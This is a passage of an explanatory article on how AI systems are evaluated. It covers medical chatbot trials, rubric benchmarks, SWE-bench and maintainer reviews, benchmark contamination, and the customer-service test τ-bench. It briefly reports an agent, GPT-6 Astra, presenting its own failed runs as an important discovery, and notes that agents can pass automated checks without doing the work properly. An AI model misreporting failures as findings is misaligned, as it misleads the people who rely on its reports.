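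The simulated patients' results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. To measure how well the simulation predicted human results, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people also scored ten points higher. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. Given the uncertainty, only GPT-4o's slope was clearly above zero. For identifying conditions, all three slopes were at or slightly below zero.

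A likely reason is that the simulated patient has the whole case description in its instructions and can easily put it into words. It was not instructed to overlook symptoms or misjudge which ones mattered. Developers of customer service agents use simulated people in a similar way.

A Chinese trial gives a more favourable example. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, made short video lessons to teach people how to consult their chatbot. They wanted to improve users' awareness of their own health needs, which they scored from the conversations. In a test with simulated patients, the lessons raised the score by 1.25 points. In a randomised trial with 2,113 people, the average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a gain of 0.61. The simulation got the direction right but predicted about twice the real benefit. (Everyone in the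 trial used the chatbot, so the result concerns the lessons and not the value of the chatbot itself.)

### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues' participants read about symptoms rather than having them, so even this study is a proxy. Results with real patients could be better or worse. A sick person can answer questions that the written scenario does not cover, and has much more reason to try hard than someone earning £2.25, but may also be frightened or too unwell to type more than a few words.

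The models are a bigger limitation, since newer ones have long replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether the public would benefit. The percentages from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how well people do with today's chatbots. The steps where information got lost are more likely to remain relevant, and later studies have looked at some of them.

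In September 2025, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared general-purpose chatbots with the National Health Service's online symptom checker on ten written cases. Across the platforms, 27 of 30 answers matched the expected level of urgency. The symptom checker flagged three emergencies immediately and asked between 8 and 22 questions about each of the other cases. ChatGPT asked only one follow-up question and Gemini asked none, but they did not need to because each written case already contained the relevant facts. This kind of test does not reward a model for asking good questions, which Bean's participants needed it to do.

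In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with a vague, misspelled message (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes, had skipped their insulin and were breathing strangely, which together are signs of a dangerous complication. All three models began with advice on home care, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply.

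In 9 of 12 runs across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers added an instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, this fell to 0 of 12. Even with this instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start.

The models usually recovered once the patient had revealed enough. When a patient mentioned an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, they corrected it in 8 of 9 runs even without the instruction. An evaluator who looked only at the end of the conversation would hardly have noticed a problem, but a real patient might have closed the app after the first reply. The experiment was small, with one run per case and model, and the researchers had chosen the cases to expose this weakness. They also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health,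 a health chatbot, which found that in more than half of the emergencies it recommended care within a day or two instead of a visit to an emergency department.

Evidence from people with real symptoms supports the idea that chatbots diagnose more accurately when they question the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of a fitness app to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot. In the basic version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, Breda and colleagues counted a list as correct if its first five entries included that diagnosis. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one.

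The interview worked about equally well whether it followed standard medical questions or let the model choose its own. This suggests that developers can reduce the first loss in Bean's study, which was caused by missing information, without a better underlying model. The interview study does not address the second loss, because it scores the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it. Its answer key also relies on people reporting their diagnoses correctly.

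In a related trial, Google researchers compared two chatbots that helped people prepare for a doctor's appointment (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*). One led people through a series of preparation steps, and the other had only minimal instructions. The researchers analyzed 866 conversations with 802 US adults. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the guided conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the others. Among people who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the guided chatbot and 57.0% after using the other.

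Clinicians' ratings and patients' ratings of how prepared they felt favoured the same chatbot on average, so either would have led a developer to the same choice. But the two ratings were not significantly correlated across individual conversations. Tan and colleagues were testing for at least a moderate correlation, above 0.30, so a weak one may still exist. A follow-up survey two weeks later, which asked how well the appointment had matched expectations, received only 95 responses.

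In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 people at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot took a medical history and sent the specialist a report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without help, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who saw the specialist as usual. The chatbot patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale).

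These are real benefits for a crowded hospital. But the trial's main outcomes do not include health, so they do not show whether a three-minute consultation serves the patient as well as a four-minute one. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to checking medical accuracy with real patients. A hundred people at a Boston clinic described their problem to AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks later the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's records, and it had been on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases. Independent clinicians judged AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical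 and less cost-effective, which an exam may not reveal.

The study had no control group, a physician watched every conversation, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study could not test the decision Bean's participants had to make. Direct evidence on that decision is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that studies of whether people act on a chatbot's medical advice relied largely on what people said they would do.

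### When the user is a clinician

Doctors, who know which facts matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis, get better results than the public did, but the results are uneven. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises several trials. In one from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Later trials found improvements in diagnosis and treatment decisions. Reviews that pool such trials report an average benefit, with large differences between studies. The effect can be very large for students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, 77.5% of the top diagnoses were correct with a model's help, compared with 32.4% without it.

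Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors decide when to trust a model. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. After judging whether the sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

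Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The citations had a strong influence in both directions:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

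In the last cell, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, but the effect is large, and it is not visible in the overall accuracy figure. An evaluator who tested CORA alone would probably count its citations as an advantage, but they help a doctor only when the answer is right.

This result does not contradict Bean's. Chanda's physicians did not have to describe a patient, because CORA received the same complete question they did. They also had to look at its answer and could choose only from the options listed. These conditions almost entirely remove the first loss and reduce the second. The accuracy score measures whether doctors answer exam-style questions better, not whether their patients recover sooner. Every physician answered alone first, so some of the improvement could come from a second look at the question.

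A large trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers to use a language model that checked their notes during consultations. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts reviewed a sample of 2,000 consultations and rated the assisted group's work higher. Its odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of the unassisted group, and its odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

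Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. This result is consistent with anything from a worthwhile reduction in failures to a very small increase. Failures were too rare to give a more precise estimate, and most patients would have recovered in either group. Better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans may still improve health, but an evaluator who had only the ratings would have expected a much clearer benefit.

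Like Bean's participants, the Kenyan clinicians often ignored advice that would have helped. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious warning, and judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of the cases, and the experts thought the decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 71.6%.

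### Scoring replies with a rubric

Trials like these take months, and developers want results whenever they change a model. Health benchmarks have therefore moved from exam questions to longer replies that a model judge grades with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations with a median of 11 criteria each. Some criteria subtract points, for example for dangerous advice.

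A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the highest number it could earn. Suppose the rubric for the vomiting patient gives 7 points for asking about diabetes and medication, 5 for listing warning signs, 3 for advice on fluids and 3 for plain wording. It also takes away 8 for telling the patient to sleep it off. (These numbers are invented.) A reply that does everything except ask about diabetes and medication scores

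(5 + 3 + 3) / (7 + 5 + 3 + 3) = 11/18, or about 61%.

The rubric has much higher requirement realism than an exam question because it can reward a model for asking questions, explaining clearly and recommending the right urgency. But because the points are added up, good marks elsewhere give the example reply a respectable score even though it missed the one fact that would have changed the advice. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, instead counts a reply as adequate only if it satisfies enough criteria together.

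HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that the judge's agreement with physicians on whether a reply met a criterion was close to the agreement between one physician and another, with a macro-F1 of 0.709 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). However, physicians themselves disagree fairly often on these decisions.

Medical guidelines support most of the criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects the results of treatment, examined the 1,135 criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. It excluded 150 that concerned matters such as formatting or asking for context. Guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%, and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking, and the paper lowers its estimate to 86% to allow for errors. This is good evidence that a high score reflects accepted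 medical advice, although comparing criteria with guidelines can't show whether a patient understood the advice.

Rubrics have more trouble with harmful advice, because their writers have to anticipate it. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, point out that HealthBench deducts points only for unsafe statements that a physician had written into the rubric, while the ways to give bad advice are practically unlimited. In their own study, physicians read 888 complete replies from four chatbots and looked for any problem. Few people would think to write a criterion for one of their examples, advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could hurt a newborn if the parents followed it.

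The physicians called between 5% and 13% of the replies unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The replies date from late 2024, so these rates are probably out of date. Only one physician assessed each question, so it is unclear how many of the problems a second physician would have confirmed. But with this method, physicians can catch mistakes that nobody expected, and a developer could then add them to a rubric.

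A broad health benchmark may also contain little that resembles a particular use. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, searched eight benchmarks for tasks in which people ask about health data they have recorded themselves, such as sleep or blood sugar, and found few in HealthBench. The benchmarks as a group concentrated on analysing data already collected and neglected other things people need help with, such as deciding what to record. Liao and Xiao's objection to HELM therefore applies here too, even though HealthBench's designers consulted hundreds of doctors.

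Even when a rubric fits the use case, the scores depend on who applies it. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots that assess how urgently patients need emergency care. One used only a prompted language model, and the other added fixed rules. Critical care doctors, people without medical training and a model judge (GPT-5.2) scored both chatbots on 40 cases.

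All three doctors preferred the chatbot without the rules. It was also safer on a separate set of 10,030 cases, where it underestimated the urgency of 13.1%, compared with 29.8% for the chatbot with the rules. An automatic readability formula gave a better score to the chatbot with the rules, which wrote shorter and simpler text. But the doctors rated that chatbot 4.96 out of 6 for clarity and the other 5.98, and across individual replies the formula's scores had almost no correlation with theirs.

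The model judge did better than the formula, but its scores for individual replies also agreed only weakly with the doctors', with an average correlation of about 0.19. The doctors gave many replies nearly full marks, which leaves little variation to predict and lowers any correlation. Scores from people without medical training hardly agreed with the doctors' either. These raters trusted both chatbots less than the doctors did and found more medical jargon in the one with the rules. It isn't obvious that the doctors' scores are the better criterion for clarity in a service the public will use.

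## Software changes: passing automated tests

Programmers used automated tests long before language models could write code. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. It takes little effort to repeat and, unlike a panel of doctors grading a chatbot, normally gives the same answer every time. An evaluator can therefore ask a model to change some software, then run the tests and count how often they pass.

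SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, where anyone may report a problem (an *issue*) or propose a change to the code. Each project's *maintainers* review the proposals and decide which to *merge* into the official software. For every task, somebody has already fixed the issue and written tests for the fix. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

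A change then counts as a success only if it passes every test in two sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which shows that the change hasn't broken other functions.

Suppose a program that prints address labels crashes when a customer has no surname, and the new test checks that it prints the first name alone. One programmer adds a line that skips the missing surname. Another copies the eighty-line function and edits the copy. A third makes the program print just the first name whenever anything goes wrong, including when the postcode is missing. If no test covers missing postcodes, all three changes pass. The maintainers would probably merge only the first, because the second means anyone who alters the labels must remember to change both functions, and the third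 means some letters go out without an address.

Maintainers need a change that fixes the issue without breaking anything else, written in the project's agreed style and in code that other people can read and alter later. SWE-bench Verified has better context realism than most benchmarks because its issues come from real projects. Its requirement realism depends on how many of the maintainers' needs its tests cover.

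### Asking the maintainers

Bean and colleagues' medical trial kept the scoring rule but had people answer the questions with the model's help. A March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, kept the tasks and the models' answers but replaced the automated tests with reviews by the people who run the projects.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands on their own. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

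The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where their projects normally handle proposals, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Some conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted debugging files the agents had left behind, and told the maintainers not to object to changes that lacked their own tests, which they would usually require. However, the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks because the code was an old version. METR told them instead that the changes had passed a set of tests.

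METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected any change that failed the benchmark's tests. Under that assumption, the average test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the average acceptance rate.

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Others solved the issue but broke something elsewhere. The most serious group did not properly solve the issue, even though they had passed the tests written for it. The last two groups matter most for judging the benchmark because they show that the gap is not only about style. The mix of reasons also varied between models. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, which a buyer could not have learned from comparing test scores.

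The gap appeared in all three projects. After the adjustment described below, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap comes from stricter project standards or from a stricter individual maintainer.

METR also expressed the gap as a difference in *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short and similar in length, so both figures involve some extrapolation, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

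### How far the maintainers agree with themselves

Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so a refusal does not prove that a change was bad. To measure this effect, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

The maintainers may have refused some of the changes because standards have risen since. But they also rated how close each change was to being ready. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. The maintainers evidently thought most of these changes were good and disagreed over the final details, where taste matters most.

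METR therefore reported acceptance as a share of what human work achieved:

normalised acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

In METR's example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. Normalising reduces the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

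This sensible correction keeps readers from blaming the models for the reviewers' inconsistency. But it assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as they reject good human ones. If their doubts mostly concern polish, and the agents' work is less polished, dividing by the same 68% could overstate or understate the agents' performance.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. If the true figure were 58% or 78%, the model in METR's example would score 59% or 44% instead of 50%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the main result still holds. Even the normalised gap is about nine times its standard error, and METR found a similar gap when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% finished.

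### Whether the gap is growing

A forecaster could correct for a gap of constant size by subtracting it. METR also asked whether maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores as newer models came out. The table shows the results under several ways of counting. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and a difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

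| How METR counted the maintainers' view | Average lead of test scores (points) | Extra rise in test scores (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| More than 80% finished | 23.8 ± 2.0 | 12.3 ± 4.0 |
| Accepted, normalised | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Accepted, normalised, only models that led the field when released | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |

The first column of numbers is stable, but the second depends heavily on the method. In METR's preferred version (the third row), the difference in growth is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern also doesn't hold for scikit-learn, where acceptance seemed to rise faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise in acceptance weak.

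Acceptance could rise by fewer points than test scores without the tests becoming less informative. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that passed, acceptance would rise half as fast as test scores and the relationship between the two would never change. METR's results are close to that pattern. They imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and raw acceptance by 12 or 13, which is roughly the same ratio as between their average levels.

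Readers of the study still disagreed about the trend. Some objected to the choice of models. Three of the five belong to Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line, and the newest is from September 2025, just before a series of releases that many programmers regard as a clear step up. These readers argued that a sample of each company's best models would have shown steady progress. Others inferred that language models had not become better at programming for over a year, because a flat line fitted to the other models predicted each model's acceptance rate better than a rising line did.

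Five models are too few to show whether the true rate is rising. When one is left out, the rising line is fitted to only four noisy points, and a flat line can easily predict the omitted result better even if the true rate is rising. METR chose mainly Anthropic models because they had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its existence, and its check with only the leading models made the trend less certain.

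The reasons for rejection are better evidence against the claim of no progress. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Those attempts would need much less work from a maintainer. The acceptance rate misses this improvement because it counts each attempt only as accepted or rejected.

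### What the reviews leave out

METR draws only limited conclusions about the agents' abilities, because each agent had a single attempt. A human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer, revises the change and submits it again. The human changes had already been reviewed, so the comparison is between the agents' first drafts and people's finished work. Better instructions might also remove many of the problems, since an agent is less likely to follow a project's conventions if nobody has told it about them.

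METR objects to interpreting a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It does not think people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

The maintainers' standard is also specific to one use case. Thousands of people depend on scikit-learn, and its maintainers will have to maintain any code they merge. Someone who writes a small program for their own use may be happy with any change that works, so passing the tests is much closer to what they need. METR adds that standards could change even in large projects, as agents write and review more of the code.

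### Tests that reject good work, and leaked answers

METR's study is about tests that let poor changes through, but tests can also fail good ones. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to try to prevent this. In 2024, the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and kept 500 that seemed fair.

OpenAI re-examined the result in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

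The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was tests that required details nobody had asked for. In one task, the issue is that a diagram tool ignores a certain kind of type label in Python code. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the original programmer happened to choose, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. In a further 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for functionality that the task description left out. For example, one change to a mathematics library fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only the last.

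These percentages apply to tasks that o3 already had trouble with, so they overstate how common faulty tasks are in the benchmark as a whole. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%.

Some models have learned details in training that the task descriptions leave out. The projects and their past fixes are public, so both can end up in the text that companies train their models on. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly mention. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

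OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, over up to 15 turns each, to see what they could reproduce. All three produced details of some tasks or their solutions that they could only have learned in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number.

Strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but these errors do not cancel out. A model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the arbitrary name a test requires, so faulty tasks favor whichever model has been exposed to the most answers. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, stopped reporting the score, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

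OpenAI later withdrew that advice. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are longer and more realistic, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five per task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken.

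This time the faults clearly ran in both directions. Besides strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the reviewers found tests that covered so little of the requested function that an unfinished change could pass. Human engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%. The scores themselves point the same way. If only 70% of the tasks are sound and a model passes 80%, then it must have passed at least 10% of the tasks despite their faults, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. (OpenAI had found leaks in SWE-bench Pro too, though fewer and less serious ones.)

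OpenAI's explanation for the faults resembles Ackerman's argument about office software. People wrote the issues and tests for colleagues who could ask what they meant, often during long discussions. A benchmark turns them into a task with a fixed rule and leaves out the discussion. Any automatic success check carries the same risk, including one that tests a customer service agent by comparing the final state of a database with an expected one.

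OpenAI's findings also bear on METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. If many tests reject good work, this assumption makes the maintainers' acceptance rate look too low. METR checked a few of the failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. Correcting for this barely altered its results. The check was small and METR had not chosen the changes at random, so it does not contradict OpenAI, whose engineers looked for problems among the hardest tasks. Test scores may exceed acceptance rates by a little less than METR estimated.

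### Time saved, and how it feels

Even a merged change may not meet a software project's need for working software that takes less of its developers' time. Developers may spend longer instructing an agent, checking its work and correcting it than they would have spent writing the code themselves.

In a randomised trial published in 2025, METR had sixteen experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use the tools. They had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%.

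The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, which is one reason the slowdown surprised both METR's researchers and outside experts. METR thinks the difference between passing tests and passing review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. An agent whose changes pass the tests half the time but need rework can easily take more of a developer's attention than it saves.

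The trial's evidence about self-reports is at least as useful. Companies often measure the benefit of AI tools by asking employees how much time they save, because a survey is much cheaper than an experiment. In this trial, a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong, even though the respondents were experts who had just done the work. Waiting for an agent may feel like less effort than writing code, and people may remember the effort better than the time.

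The slowdown does not show that AI slows programmers in general. The trial was small, and developers who know a large project well have less to gain from help than newcomers do. It also used tools from early 2025, which are now very old.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which are probably the ones where AI saves the most time. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger and decided to redesign the experiment.

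Randomised trials are usually the best way to measure a benefit like this, but they require people who are willing to work without the tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* points to an alternative, which is to estimate time savings by automatically analysing transcripts of agents at work. This lets everyone keep their tools, but the analyst has to estimate how long the work would have taken without them, and that estimate could be wrong for the same reasons as the developers' own estimates.

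Companies also count output. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments with the help of agents. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. OpenAI still believed that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, based partly on its staff's impressions. The 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about such impressions, but a weak one, because agents in 2026 can do much more.

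### Agents in late 2026

The models that METR's maintainers reviewed are more than a year old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's newest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and on the group's largely software-based tasks the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

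These tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so the 27 hours can't be compared directly with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 minutes, but progress on work that a program can check has clearly been very fast. The maintainer study has no results for these newer models, so it's unclear how many of their changes a project would merge at the first attempt.

METR also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers decided whether the evaluations would be useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of them useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.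 Models are improving on these tasks too, from a much lower starting point, but nobody can yet say how quickly because grading is slow and subjective.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that benchmark tasks are easier than the work employees give to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published for its own agents in November 2026. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A single score for "coding" or "research" would hide the difference between these two kinds of work.

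Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. He used general benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, and compared this estimate with data on internal work. The estimate was 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google.

The multiples are less reliable than the direction of the gap. Naam had to convert an index of many benchmarks into METR's time horizons to make the comparison. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. Benchmarks usually leave out tasks that nobody can do. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, so the gap is not just a result of Naam's calculations.

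The research group Epoch AI ran the most direct test. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own jobs, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models each received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt and no human help.

Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

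Hong and colleagues explain that a person who had submitted any of this work would have had to redo or revise it, despite the score of 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. As with the medical rubrics, such a report can earn points for many correct details even though its conclusion is worthless.

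Newer models have not yet changed the outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch therefore could not tell from even the best general score available whether it could hand over a piece of work.

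Like the maintainers' reviews, Epoch's test allows only one attempt, so it measures whether a model can replace an employee, not how much time it could save one. The choice of tasks also tends to make the results look discouraging. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score could stay well below 100% even as models take over more of the work.

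## Customer service agents: simulated users and automatic success checks

A customer service agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them, whereas an agent that fixes software usually gets the whole task at the start. Customers leave things out, misread questions and change their minds. They need their order or booking handled correctly without too much effort on their part, and the company needs the agent to follow its rules. Testing an agent on real customers is slow, and its mistakes would affect real orders, so developers usually have a language model play the customer and a program check the result.

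### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing database records. The model playing the customer receives a short description, hidden from the agent, of who the customer is and what the customer wants. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

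In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If Davis has to choose, they want the option that saves more money, and they want to know the savings for each. In the task description, Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

Afterwards, a program checks two things. The final database must be identical to the expected one, in which the only change is the return of the water bottle. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

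r = r_action × r_output,

where both terms are either 0 or 1, so a mistake in the database or in the messages makes the whole conversation a failure.

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could pass this check without doing the job properly. If it returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, it would break the shop's rules and still score 1. But they preferred the check to human judgments, which they considered subjective and noisy. To make it fair, they rewrote the descriptions until each seemed to allow only one correct outcome, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to find the ambiguous ones.

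A conversation with the shop's agent cost about 61 cents in 2024, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. At that price, a developer can repeat each task many times and measure consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

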